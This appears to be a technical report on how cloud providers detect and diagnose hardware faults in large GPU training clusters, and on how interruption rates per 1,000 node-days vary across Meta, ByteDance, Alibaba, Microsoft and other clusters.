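Customers sometimes find faults that the provider has missed. Google Cloud's *Report faulty host* explains how they can report poor performance, silent data corruption or an unrecoverable GPU error, and add a description. The VM keeps running for about 10 to 12 minutes while Google processes the report, then stops for the repair, which usually takes 3 to 14 days. For A4 and A3 Ultra machines, Google tries to move the VM to another server in the meantime.

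Customers' reports of faulty hosts matter most for silent data corruption, which Google is unlikely to notice from outside. They can also reveal something about the customer's work. For example, Google Cloud's sample *gcloud compute instances report-host-as-faulty* command includes the description "affecting our ML job".

Microsoft offers a similar service for Azure, called Impact Reporting, and uses the reports to help assess service health. According to instructions on SkillsMP, a third-party site, Microsoft's documentation lists 26 categories of impact. The instructions also include a step for copying the physical server's name before rebooting the VM, because customers may be unable to retrieve the name if the server goes down.

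An observer cannot rely on customers' reports for a complete record of faults, because a customer with spare nodes may stop using a bad one and report it later, or never.

### Alibaba's Aegis

The most detailed published account of how a cloud provider diagnoses its customers' training failures is Alibaba Cloud's *Evolution of Aegis* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2025). It describes a system that finds the faulty device without changes to the customer's code. ByteDance's MegaScale instead monitors critical sections of the training program, which works because ByteDance owns the program. Dong and colleagues considered that approach unrealistic for a public cloud, where many customers keep the details of their models secret.

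The first phase of Aegis, in use since September 2023, combines logs from the operating system, network cards and switches with the output of the training program and the communication library. When a job fails, Aegis works through these steps:

1. If a node has an error that always stops training, such as an uncorrectable ECC error or a missing GPU, remove the node and restart the job.
2. If errors such as lost connections appear on only two nodes, remove both, even though one may be healthy.
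3. If more nodes have such errors, check whether the failed connections have the same source or destination. If so, the GPU at that end is the likely culprit.
4. If there is no such pattern, check the configuration and the network.
5. If the cause is still unknown, take all the job's nodes out of service and test them.

Aegis checks the servers before the network because the visible errors are misleading. A failed job often ends with communication timeouts on most of its nodes, but 71% of the failures with errors on several nodes were unrelated to the network.

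In the last step, each node first tests itself. Alibaba then trains a comparable model on separate groups of nodes and keeps dividing the group that fails. In one case, a failure on 1,500 GPUs recurred when all the nodes trained together but not in any smaller group. The cause was a switch higher up in the network, which the small groups barely used. It silently dropped packets larger than 1 kilobyte. Alibaba's regular network probes had missed the fault because they were only 64 bytes long.

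Dong and colleagues write that the first phase poses no privacy risk because it relies on existing data, but that data includes the training program's own output, which a provider of bare metal or plain VMs would not normally have.

The second phase, from June 2024, uses a modified communication library. Training frameworks load this library as a separate component, so customers can keep their code but have to run Alibaba's version. Because customers use many different releases, Alibaba has to provide a modified copy of each.

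For each GPU, the library counts the collective operations it has started and the network requests it has issued and completed. Suppose a job on four GPUs times out. If three GPUs have started 812 operations and the fourth has started only 811, the fourth never reached the last operation, so the problem arose during its calculations. If all four have started 812 but one has issued 40 network requests and completed only 37, Alibaba examines the network between that GPU and the ones it was exchanging data with. Healthy GPUs also report timeouts, which makes the timeouts ambiguous, and the counts resolve much of that ambiguity.

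The library also finds GPUs that calculate too slowly. A slow GPU joins each collective operation late, but all GPUs finish it together, so the slow one spends the least time in it. Aegis flags any GPU that spends less than 80% of the average time. If three GPUs spend 2 seconds in an operation and a fourth spends 1.2, the average is 1.8 seconds and the threshold is 1.44, so Aegis flags the fourth.

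Like CoMMA's data, these counts also show which GPUs are working in step.

Aegis also tests nodes before customers receive them. Of the training tasks that failed, 73% failed within the first ten minutes, often because of faulty nodes or recent software updates. Once a customer has a node, Alibaba can no longer test it freely, so it checks configurations, single nodes and groups of nodes just before the handover. The full check takes less than ten minutes. Alibaba considered that too long before every job on its managed platform, so it uses a one-minute version there. The checks stop 1% to 2% of nodes from reaching customers.

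Dong and colleagues report these effects:

| Part of Aegis | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | Idle time during diagnosis | Down 71% in the next month |
| Second phase | Idle time during diagnosis | Down a further 91% |
| Second phase | Share of failures diagnosed without taking all nodes out of service | Up from 77% to nearly 100% |
| Checks before delivery | Restarts | Down 45% in the next month, and eventually 85% |
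| Diagnosis of slow jobs | Time lost to slowdowns | Down 71% |

Alibaba took these measurements on its own model training team's jobs, because it keeps customers' figures confidential. The team's jobs grew more than fortyfold over the 16 months, and idle time rose again in November 2023, when their size quadrupled. The first phase coincided with a doubling in job size, which makes the 71% reduction more impressive. The evidence for the second phase is weaker because the data end in August 2024, at most three months after its introduction, and neither phase had a comparison group without Aegis. The system probably helped a great deal, but the figures do not measure how much it helps outside customers, who may refuse the modified library or withhold their logs.

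### Incidents at Microsoft

Diagnosis can take days when the provider has no access to the customer's system. In *AidAI*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,300 incidents on three Microsoft GPU clusters that served customers between April 2023 and March 2024. The median time to mitigate an incident was 52.5 hours, and the mean was 83 hours even with the most extreme cases excluded.

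Yang and colleagues attribute much of the delay to a knowledge gap between customers and the provider. Customers often lack the expertise to describe a problem well. In samples of ten incidents with the same cause, customers' descriptions fell into five to eight distinct groups on average.

In one incident, a customer reported that a program could not find a GPU and that the VM's kernel log contained Xid 119. This looked like a hardware fault, and a reboot helped for a while, but the error returned when the customer's workload ran. The cause was a mismatch between the driver versions in the VM and the customer's container. Microsoft could hardly have found this from outside, because the Xid line and both software versions were in the customer's system.

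Customers lack information as well. On Microsoft's VMs, eight network cards carry traffic between GPUs, and a ninth, an Ethernet card, handles control traffic. Microsoft's engineers knew which card was which, but one customer did not and included the Ethernet card in its NCCL settings by mistake. This caused an error that resembled a hardware failure.

The 52.5 hours include both time lost to poor communication and time needed for repairs. Yang and colleagues do not separate the two, so the figure does not measure the knowledge gap itself. It also does not show how long jobs were down. A customer with spare nodes can restart a job long before Microsoft resolves the incident, so the time a provider closes an incident is a poor guide to when the job resumed.

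### When the customer shares nothing

Suppose a customer rents VMs, installs its own software, turns off all reporting to the provider and never contacts support. One of its GPUs then loses its PCIe connection, as in the invented log in the previous section. Only the customer has the Xid lines, but the provider's management controller may record the PCIe fault, and on some newer machines the provider's GPU measurements may include it too. Once the program exits, the provider can also see that power use has fallen on all the job's nodes and that traffic through their switch ports has stopped.

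If a programming mistake had stopped the same job, the provider would have seen only the drop in power and traffic, with no hardware fault to explain it.

The provider also knows which machines it has rented to the customer, and for how long. This sets an upper limit on the size of any job the customer runs there, but the actual jobs may be far smaller. A customer with 200 nodes could be running one job on all of them or twenty jobs on ten nodes each. In a managed service, the scheduler's records would show which. For bare metal and VMs where the customer runs its own scheduler, the provider has to infer job size from the timing of faults, power use and network traffic.

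## How often are large training runs interrupted, and by what?

A provider needs to know how often jobs of a known size stop before it can estimate a job's size from its interruptions. In counts published by several companies, most runs on roughly 10,000 GPUs or more had 1.5 to 4 interruptions per 1,000 node-days. At that rate, a job on 2,000 nodes would stop three to eight times a day. GPUs and their memory were the most common cause in Meta's runs. Software errors and the engineers' own changes to the training program also cause many stops, especially on smaller clusters.

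### Counts from the first large runs

Meta trained OPT, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 A100 GPUs. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* cites Meta's records of more than 40 interruptions in two weeks. With eight GPUs to a node, the conversion is:

992 GPUs ÷ 8 = 124 nodes

124 nodes × 14 days = 1,736 node-days

40 interruptions ÷ 1,736 node-days × 1,000 = 23 interruptions per 1,000 node-days

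At that rate, a job on 16,000 GPUs would stop about 46 times a day. Later runs of that size did far better.

Jiang and colleagues report that ByteDance used its MegaScale system to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on more than 10,000 GPUs, in a run that lasted "several weeks" and restarted over 100 times. The 12,288 GPUs often associated with MegaScale were used in a separate speed test. Without the exact number of GPUs and days, any restart rate is only a rough estimate. On 1,250 nodes, 100 restarts would be 3.8 per 1,000 node-days over three weeks, or 1.4 over eight weeks.

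ByteDance's software found and fixed over 90% of the faults in this run automatically. Each node regularly sends the control program a signal that includes the state of its training processes, their latest output and the amount of network traffic. Every training step produces a similar pattern of traffic, so a sharp drop suggests a problem even when no program reports an error. A drop alerts an engineer, and a complete halt in traffic starts the recovery procedure. Each node then measures the bandwidth between its GPUs, memory and network cards, and runs an all-reduce with its neighbors on the same switch.

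Detection and testing took less than ten minutes on average. After resuming from a checkpoint, the job needed up to 15 minutes to return to the point where it had stopped. Overall, it spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

The number of interruptions also depends on software settings. ByteDance found that NCCL's default timeout was too short for a job to survive link flaps of a few seconds, so its engineers set a longer one. Two clusters with equally bad cables can therefore have different interruption rates.

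### What stopped Llama 3

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of this run. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example to upgrade firmware or change the training data. The other 419 were unexpected:

16,384 GPUs ÷ 8 = 2,048 nodes

2,048 nodes × 54 days = 110,592 node-days

419 interruptions ÷ 110,592 node-days × 1,000 = 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 node-days

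The rate is 4.2 when planned stops are included. Meta writes that it used "up to" 16,000 GPUs, so the true rate would be higher if the job ran on fewer GPUs for some of the 54 days.

Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches or cables 35. Meta's table lists the 148 as 30.1%, but 148 ÷ 419 is 35.3%. The counts add up to 419, while the percentages add up to only 94.9%, so the 30.1% is almost certainly the misprint. The same error affects Meta's statement that GPU problems made up 58.7% of unexpected interruptions. The counts give 268 out of 419, or 64.0%. Trade press coverage such as Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* repeated the 30.1% alongside the 148.

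*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) wrongly cites the run as having a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours. That interval is 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, which include planned stops and software bugs. Meta attributes about 78% of the 419 unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which works out to one hardware interruption about every four hours. Epoch AI's rate of one failure per GPU every 50,000 hours also includes software bugs, because it is based on all 419 unexpected interruptions.

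Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days because software handled the other stops. The job spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, as with MegaScale.

### Software errors and deliberate restarts

Meta's count covers a single job. Wan and colleagues instead cover every language model training job on a ByteDance platform over three months, 778,135 in total. That is about 8,500 jobs a day, so most of them must have been small or short. The records contain 55,365 incidents, or about seven for every 100 jobs:

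| Incident | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA error (an operation on the GPU failed) | 19,968 | 36.1% |
| Main processors overloaded or out of memory | 11,662 | 21.1% |
| Manual restart to change code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |
| Job hang | 5,506 | 9.9% |
| Insufficient disk space | 2,755 | 5.0% |
| InfiniBand error | 1,599 | 2.9% |
| Loss of speed, or results that are not valid numbers | 590 | 1.1% |
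| GPU memory error or unavailable GPU | 264 | 0.5% |
| Storage, container, operating system and other errors | 3,439 | 6.2% |

An error message or exit code pointed to the problem in 71.7% of ByteDance's incidents, which the company calls explicit. Hangs, slowdowns and invalid numbers, which give no such clue, made up 11.0%.

GPU memory errors and unavailable GPUs account for only 0.5% of incidents in ByteDance's table, but the table lists symptoms, so other GPU faults may be counted as CUDA errors or hangs. Wan and colleagues also give root causes for three symptoms, from one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. Of 62 illegal memory accesses, 41 came from the user's code and 21 from infrastructure, a category that includes storage and system software as well as hardware. NVIDIA's guidance treats access to an invalid address (Xid 31) mainly as a program error, but in this small sample about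 a third of such errors had another cause. Infrastructure caused 21 of the 26 hangs, and user code caused the other five.

The three-month records do not include the number of nodes the jobs used, so we cannot calculate a rate per node-day from them. Wan and colleagues report enough to calculate one for two jobs, each on 9,600 GPUs (1,200 nodes). ByteDance trained a conventional ("dense") model for three months in one job, and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, for one month in the other.

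| | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Node-days | 1,200 × 90 = 108,000 | 1,200 × 30 = 36,000 |
| Node replaced after an explicit failure | 128 | 71 |
| Nodes replaced after a hang or slowdown | 15 | 9 |
| Return to an earlier version of the code | 12 | 14 |
| Manual restart for a code or data change | 20 | 31 |
| Total | 175 | 125 |
| Total per 1,000 node-days | 1.6 | 3.5 |
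| Without manual restarts | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Wan and colleagues attribute the mixture-of-experts model's trouble to its many custom optimizations, which led to more code problems and restarts. But nodes also needed replacing more often, at 2.2 per 1,000 node-days compared with 1.3, which new code does not obviously explain.

Both totals are probably too low, because they leave out stops that ByteDance resolved by restarting on the same nodes with the same code. When the automatic checks don't identify a bad node, ByteDance's system works through these steps:

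1. Stop the job and run diagnostic tests on the nodes.
2. If all nodes pass, assume that the fault was temporary and restart.
3. If the job fails again, return to an earlier version of the code.
4. If it still fails, rerun a smaller version of the job on groups of nodes to find the bad one.

In the last step, ByteDance groups the nodes in two ways. Suppose there are 24 nodes, numbered 0 to 23, and node 13 occasionally calculates wrong results. The system first splits the nodes into six groups of four consecutive numbers, and the group with nodes 12 to 15 fails. It then groups the nodes by their remainder after division by six, and the group with nodes 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Node 13 is the only node in both failing groups.

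Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, immediately replacing a node resolved 32.5% of failures, a plain restart 22.7%, returning to earlier code 9.2%, and the group test 1.2%. A single programming error may stop a job twice before the system returns to earlier code, so one cause can produce several interruptions.

An interruption therefore does not prove that any part is broken. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering jobs without replacing hardware, defines a "hardware-operable failure" as one after which training can resume on the same GPUs without a reset or repair. It cites ByteDance's 22.7% and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes resolved 73% of failures. About 32% of the failures in ByteDance's large jobs needed no new hardware, if one includes those fixed by returning to earlier code.

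Manual restarts are also hard to separate from failures. ByteDance makes urgent code changes immediately but holds others for up to 24 hours so that it can make them when a failure has already stopped the job. A job that stops because of a bad GPU may therefore resume with different code.

Deliberate restarts raise the interruption rate of a small job much more than that of a large one. An engineer who restarts a job once a day adds eight interruptions per 1,000 node-days on 125 nodes, but only 0.8 on 1,200 nodes. Wan and colleagues show a 1,000-GPU job that infrastructure problems and manual changes split into 28 stretches of training over ten days. Those 27 interruptions amount to about 22 per 1,000 node-days, almost the same rate as for OPT.

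ByteDance's three-month job spent up to 97% of elapsed time on productive training, a measure called the effective training time ratio. The remaining 3% is about 65 hours, or 22 minutes for each of the 175 incidents. The Llama 3 job lost less than 10% of 54 days, which is under 17 minutes for each of its 466 interruptions. By this rough estimate, ByteDance's job spent a larger share of its time training because it stopped about twice a day instead of almost nine times, not because it recovered faster.

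### What changed at Meta by 2026

Salpekar and colleagues list the causes of 678 unexpected interruptions in Meta's recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job was interrupted 2.3 times per 1,000 node-days, or 9.2 times a day, so 678 interruptions correspond to roughly 74 days of training.

The table compares this job with Llama 3, using the corrected percentage for faulty GPUs. Rates are per 1,000 node-days, and the rate of 2.3 is assumed to refer to the same 678 interruptions.

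| Cause | Llama 3: count (share) | Llama 3: rate | 32,000-GPU job: count (share) | 32,000-GPU job: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35.3%) | 1.34 | 50 (7.4%) | 0.17 |
| GPU memory (HBM) | 72 (17.2%) | 0.65 | 155 (22.9%) | 0.53 |
| PCIe device | not listed | – | 122 (18.0%) | 0.41 |
| Software bug | 54 (12.9%) | 0.49 | 48 (7.1%) | 0.16 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8.4%) | 0.32 | 36 (5.3%) | 0.12 |
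| Host maintenance | 32 (7.6%) | 0.29 | 42 (6.2%) | 0.14 |
| Memory on the GPU chip itself (SRAM) | 19 (4.5%) | 0.17 | 8 (1.2%) | 0.03 |
| GPU system processor | 17 (4.1%) | 0.15 | not listed | – |
| NCCL timeout | 7 (1.7%) | 0.06 | 61 (9.0%) | 0.21 |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1.4%) | 0.05 | 37 (5.5%) | 0.13 |
| Solid-state disk | 3 (0.7%) | 0.03 | 30 (4.4%) | 0.10 |
| Kernel fault or system reboot | not listed | – | 77 (11.4%) | 0.26 |
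| Other or unknown | 26 (6.2%) | 0.24 | 12 (1.8%) | 0.04 |
| Total | 419 | 3.8 | 678 | 2.3 |

The rate of faulty GPUs changed the most, falling by almost 90%. Salpekar and colleagues credit the "aggressive isolation" of malfunctioning GPUs and earlier work on specific kinds of failure. Some of the fall may come from reclassification, because the new PCIe category includes GPUs that reported uncorrectable errors. But even if every PCIe failure had counted as a faulty GPU, the rate would still have fallen from 1.34 to 0.58.

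High-bandwidth memory (HBM) on the GPU is now the leading cause of interruptions, although HBM failures per node-day fell by about a fifth. Its share rose only because other failures declined faster, so a reader who saw only the percentages could wrongly conclude that GPU memory had become less reliable.

Silent data corruption became more than twice as frequent, but Meta traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers, an average of about five each, so they were not 37 independent faults. The servers were difficult to find. Some investigations took several days, and in the meantime a bad server could stop the job again. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to values above ten million, and engineers worked out which server had held them.

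Meta also lost less time per interruption. The job's effective training time was 95% to 97%, so it lost 43 to 72 minutes a day, or about five to eight minutes for each of its 9.2 daily interruptions.

Newer hardware does not guarantee a low rate. The Lablup cluster has NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs, yet its 23 abnormal terminations come to 7.0 per 1,000 node-days on the 60 nodes used for training. The 17 failure events from hardware monitoring come to 4.9 per 1,000 node-days across all 63 nodes. Both rates are very uncertain because there were so few events. Even if the terminations were independent, a 95% confidence interval for their rate would run from 4.4 to 10.5.

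The table below puts all these runs in the same unit:

| Job | GPUs | Period | Interruptions | Per 1,000 node-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, OPT | 992 | 2 weeks | Over 40 | Over 23 |
| ByteDance, MegaScale | Over 10,000 | Several weeks | Over 100 | Roughly 1.4 to 3.8 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 54 days | 419 unexpected | 3.8 |
| ByteDance, small job | 1,000 | 10 days | 27, some manual | 22 |
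| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | 3 months | 175, including 20 manual | 1.6 |
| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model | 9,600 | 1 month | 125, including 31 manual | 3.5 |
| Meta, 32,000-GPU job | About 32,000 | About 74 days (calculated) | 678 unexpected | 2.3 |
| Upstage, Solar Open | 480 | About 55 days | 23 | 7.0 |

The three smallest jobs have the highest rates, partly because programming errors and manual restarts do not become rarer on a smaller cluster, and dividing them by fewer nodes gives a higher rate. Companies probably also prepare more carefully for a run on 10,000 GPUs.

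### One failure every 18 minutes?

The highest rate for a very large job follows from the 18-minute interval that Salpekar and colleagues give for 100,000 GPUs:

100,000 GPUs ÷ 8 = 12,500 nodes

24 hours ÷ 18 minutes = 80 failures per day

80 failures ÷ 12,500 node-days × 1,000 = 6.4 failures per 1,000 node-days

This is 2.8 times the rate of the 32,000-GPU job. Even at the higher Llama 3 rate of 3.8, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop only about once every 30 minutes.

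There are several possible explanations. Epoch AI points out that new hardware usually fails more often at first, and a cluster of 100,000 GPUs may have been new. A job that spans several buildings also depends on more network equipment per node, and its software has more to coordinate. But Salpekar and colleagues do not break down the failures at this size by cause, so there is no way to choose between them. Their test on 98,000 GPUs was too short to measure a failure rate, though Meta may have records from other jobs of this size.

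The difference matters for Meta's argument that synchronous training becomes impractical at this size. If the job stops every 18 minutes and each restart takes ten minutes, it trains for only eight, an effective training time of 44%. If it stops every 50 minutes, as the rate of 2.3 implies, it trains for 40, or 80%. Both calculations leave out the work repeated after returning to the last checkpoint. Meta expects the same 80% from its method of restarting only part of the job, assuming a failure every 18 minutes.

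### Why causes cannot be added across companies

These lists of causes use different categories, so they can't be reliably combined into one large sample. If a bank of GPU memory wears out and a job crashes, Meta would list the interruption under GPU memory once it had found the cause. ByteDance might list a CUDA error, because that is what the training program reported. Lablup starts from the Xid code and assigns it to a category taken from Minder, a system for detecting faulty machines. Adding up the "GPU memory" entries would miss an unknown number of ByteDance's memory faults.

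Some categories, such as NCCL timeouts, do not identify a cause. Meta has a tool that finds the server responsible for a hang, and in a test with about 1,500 artificial failures, it picked the right one 97.8% of the time. But finding the server does not show whether the hardware or the software failed.

Meta's categories are not consistent either. Its account of the 32,000-GPU job seems to count disks with a firmware bug as PCIe devices, but the table also has a separate row for disks. Both Meta papers attribute 78% of interruptions to hardware, yet they seem to define hardware differently. The Llama 3 counts match that figure only without the network faults. For the newer job, all rows that name a hardware problem, including the network and silent data corruption, add up to only 65%. Meta must have counted other rows as hardware too, perhaps host maintenance and reboots.

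Companies also differ in what they count. ByteDance's list of incidents includes slowdowns, during which a job keeps running, and restarts that engineers chose to make. Meta leaves planned stops out of its count of 419 interruptions, but the line between planned and unplanned is unclear. It writes that maintenance interrupted Llama 3 training at least once a day, although there were only 47 planned stops in 54 days. The statement makes sense if it also covers some of the 32 interruptions that the table lists as unplanned host maintenance.

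The number of replaced nodes is an unreliable measure of how many were faulty. After a hang, ByteDance may remove a whole group of about eight nodes, even though usually only one or two are faulty, because finding the exact node would take longer. Lablup notes that operators also exclude nodes for slow performance or as a precaution. When comparing companies, it is safer to use the total number of interruptions in a job of known size than the count for any single cause, as long as each company reports planned stops separately, as Meta did for Llama 3.

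## How much do fault rates vary between clusters, chips and months?

The simplest way to estimate a job's size from its interruptions is to divide the number per day by the failure rate per node. If nodes fail twice as often as the observer assumes, the job will look twice its real size. Published rates differ almost threefold between two clusters of the same design, and sevenfold between months on one of them.

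### Two clusters of the same design

Comparing Meta's research clusters RSC-1 and RSC-2 is unusually fair because both use eight-GPU A100 servers, an InfiniBand network and the Slurm scheduler, and they had similar average utilization (83% and 85%). Kokolis and colleagues calculate 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days for RSC-1 and 2.34 for RSC-2 from 11 months of records on 4 million jobs. At those rates, a job would fail once a day on average if it used about 154 nodes on RSC-1 or 427 on RSC-2.

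These rates cover jobs on more than 128 GPUs. A job counts as failed if Slurm recorded a node failure, or if the program exited with an error around the time a serious health check failed. This definition leaves out most programming errors and manual restarts. Meta's count for Llama 3 includes software bugs, yet its rate of 3.8 is well below RSC-1's.

Technicians also replaced GPUs about three times as often on RSC-1 as on RSC-2, so the gap can't come only from how Meta classified failed jobs. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that RSC-1's workloads, which include training large language models, may strain the GPUs more than those on RSC-2, which mostly serves computer vision. If so, the failure rate depends partly on the customer's program, which an outside observer does not know.

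### How one cluster changed within a year

The 30-day average on RSC-1 ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days. For a job on 100 nodes, that is 7.5 to 52.5 failures a month. Chance alone would produce much less variation. At a steady rate of 6.5 per 1,000 node-days, the same job would average 19.5 failures a month, with between 11 and 28 in most months.

The main causes of failure also changed over time. In late 2023, a driver bug caused most of the failures on RSC-1 until Meta fixed it. In spring 2024, lost connections to shared storage became a leading cause after Meta introduced a health check for them. In early summer, bad InfiniBand links on a few nodes raised the failure rate on both clusters.

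A new health check can raise the reported fault rate even if the hardware is no worse. Suppose 100 nodes run for ten days. Five jobs fail because of GPU errors that a health check detects. Three more fail because a node loses its connection to storage, which no check detects. Those three jobs exit with an ordinary program error, so the operator does not attribute them to the infrastructure and reports 5 failures per 1,000 node-days. The operator then adds a check for lost storage connections. If the same eight failures happen over the next ten days, the reported rate rises to 8 per 1,000 node-days.

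On RSC-1, 24% of all jobs ended because the program returned an error, while Slurm recorded a failed node as the cause for only 0.1%. Many failures therefore remain unexplained, and each new check can add some of them to the count of hardware faults.

A new check can also add interruptions. Meta treats a missing storage connection as severe, so the scheduler immediately removes the node and restarts every job on it, including jobs that might have finished without that connection. An observer who only counts stops would see these extra restarts but not a change in how Meta classifies a failure.

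### A100 and H100 errors on Delta

Rates also differ between generations of chips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) compares A100 and H100 GPUs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois where most nodes have four GPUs. It counts errors in the logs, whether or not a job failed.

The study gives the average time between errors on a node, which converts to the unit used here. For example, an A100 node had an error in the GPU system processor (GSP) every 590 hours on average:

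24 hours ÷ 590 hours × 1,000 = 40.7 errors per 1,000 node-days

| Error | A100: count | A100: rate | H100: count | H100: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU system processor (Xid 119, 120) | 3,857 | 40.7 | 3 | 0.14 |
| NVLink (Xid 74) | 1,922 | 20.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Link to the power management unit (Xid 122, 123) | 77 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 34 (calculated) | 0.36 | 24 (calculated) | 1.1 |
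| Uncontained memory error (Xid 95) | 11 | 0.12 | 19 | 0.86 |
| All critical errors, including types not listed | 14,821 | 156 | 1,821 | 82 |

Most of the errors in the unlisted types are probably Xid 31, often a program error.

GSP errors almost disappeared on the H100s. Cui and colleagues credit newer drivers and the tighter packaging of the GH200 modules, which combine an H100 GPU with an NVIDIA CPU. A driver patch also fixed GSP timeouts at Meta, so an operator can change a chip's error rate by updating its driver.

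On Delta, an H100 had an uncorrectable memory error about once in 89,000 hours, 3.2 times as often as an A100, which had one about every 283,000 hours. But each H100 has 96 gigabytes of memory and each A100 only 40. Per gigabyte, the time between errors is only a quarter shorter on the H100, and with 24 and 34 errors, that difference could easily be chance.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The A100 data cover 895 days, while the H100 data cover only the first 146 days of regular operation. The H100s also averaged only 20% utilization during their early deployment, compared with 51% for the A100s, and a GPU that does little work has fewer opportunities to fail.

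### From errors to failed jobs

Delta logged 156 errors per 1,000 node-days, 24 times the failure rate on RSC-1, which uses the same kind of chip and has twice as many GPUs per node. Delta's hardware was not 24 times worse, because its rate counts logged errors rather than failures. Technicians replaced four A100s over the 895 days, about one for every 3,700 logged errors.

The count is high partly because Cui and colleagues merged repeated messages only if they came from the same GPU within five seconds of each other. A faulty GPU that logged the same message every ten seconds for an hour would add 360 errors to the count. Many errors also do no harm. Only 54% of jobs that encountered an NVLink error failed, and NVLink errors can occur when no job is using the link.

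Cui and colleagues also matched errors to failed jobs. Over two and a half years, including a test phase, 4,322 jobs failed within 20 seconds of a GPU error. Delta had 206 nodes with A100s or A40s and 855 days of logs, so the rate was about 25 failed jobs per 1,000 node-days. Excluding the 3,760 jobs that had encountered Xid 31 lowers the rate to 3.2.

Even those 562 remaining failures may have had few separate causes. Up to 514 of the jobs hit an uncontained memory error, which can stop one job after another on the same GPU until someone resets it. During the test phase, one such error lasted 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it.

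### Which parts fail

The mix of faults varies at least as much as the rate. ByteDance developed Minder, a system for finding faulty machines, on clusters with about 1,500 nodes and more than 10,000 GPUs. In Minder's fault breakdown, as reprinted by Lablup, memory errors detected by ECC are the largest category at 38.9%, followed by failed GPU operations (CUDA errors) at 14.6%. NVLink errors make up only 1.7%. On Lablup's Korean cluster, NVLink errors were the largest specific category, with 5 of 17 failure events in 55 days, while memory errors accounted for only two.

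Some of this difference comes from how the faults were detected. Lablup relied mainly on Xid codes, which do not cover PCIe links running at reduced speed, missing network cards or faulty optical cables. These three problems account for 13.2% of Minder's faults. Lablup also left out CUDA errors because they concern the program.

Shares can differ just as much within one company. GPU memory errors and unavailable GPUs made up only 0.5% of the ByteDance incidents that Wan and colleagues list by symptom, so an analyst cannot apply Minder's 38.9% to job interruptions in general.

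Clusters that use the same chip can also differ in the hardware around it. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s built by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Each eight-GPU server has one InfiniBand card, while NVIDIA's A100 server, the model Meta used, has nine network cards. NVLink connects DeepSeek's GPUs only in pairs, so the servers have no NVSwitch chips. The cluster needs 122 network switches, compared with 1,320 for an equivalent cluster of NVIDIA's servers. DeepSeek's cluster has far fewer cards, links and switches that can break, so there is little reason to expect its network faults to match Meta's.

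Kokolis and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs in one rack, changes the unit of repair from a server to a rack. At the same failure rate per GPU, 5 failures per 1,000 node-days on eight-GPU servers would become 45 per 1,000 rack-days. The new cooling, cabling and NVLink switches could raise or lower that figure, so the actual rate needs to be measured on these racks.

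### Five counts for one cluster

Lablup's records show that the fault rate depends on what the operator counts. Lablup counted 17 failure events. For a closer analysis, it recorded each affected node and time separately and counted 21 failures in 14 downtimes. Two nodes can fail in the same downtime. On October 23, 2025, for example, one node had an NVLink error and another had a memory error.

Of the 21 failures, 13 were GPU hardware failures, four were nodes that had become slow, and four had no known cause. Lablup wanted to find out whether other measurements change before a GPU fails, which required knowing exactly which node failed and when. It therefore analyzed only the ten hardware failures with an Xid that established both.

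The same ten failures seem to appear in the count of 17 events, where Xid codes also identify ten. The lists differ in their failures without an Xid, with seven in the count of 17 and eleven in the other. For these, someone has to decide whether a slow or silent node counts as one failure, several or none.

Including the 23 abnormal terminations from the training program's records, there are five counts for the same cluster and period. The lowest count, ten, gives a rate of 2.9 per 1,000 node-days, and the highest gives 7.0. The difference between these rates is almost as large as the difference between RSC-1 and RSC-2.

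The counts are also small. If the 17 events were independent, a 95% confidence interval for their rate would be 2.9 to 7.9. NVLink errors lead with only five events, and one node had two NVLink failures on the same day.

### A few bad nodes

Five of the ten failures with an Xid happened on two nodes, one of which failed three times in six weeks. If ten failures were spread at random across 63 nodes, the chance that at least one node had three or more would be about 3%.

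The exclusions on this cluster look even more concentrated. Across 224 training sessions in 73 days, three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of the times a node was left out of a session. None of the three had an Xid failure.

A node can be excluded without being faulty. A 60-node job on 63 nodes leaves out three even if all of them work, so each node would miss 4.8% of sessions by chance. Most nodes had exclusion rates below 5%. Operators who distrusted a node kept it out of large jobs by starting a small single-node session on it. On the most excluded node, such sessions covered all of the time it was left out, and on the other two they covered 97% and 69%. The operators were mostly worried about slow training, but they did not measure the speed of each training step, so they could notice a slow node only by comparing sessions.

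Users' suspicions about nodes were also a poor guide at Meta, where Kokolis and colleagues found that the number of jobs that had excluded a node did not correlate strongly with that node's failures. They therefore looked for "lemon" nodes, which cause repeated failures but pass the usual checks, using signals such as repair tickets, failed jobs and the variety of Xid codes.

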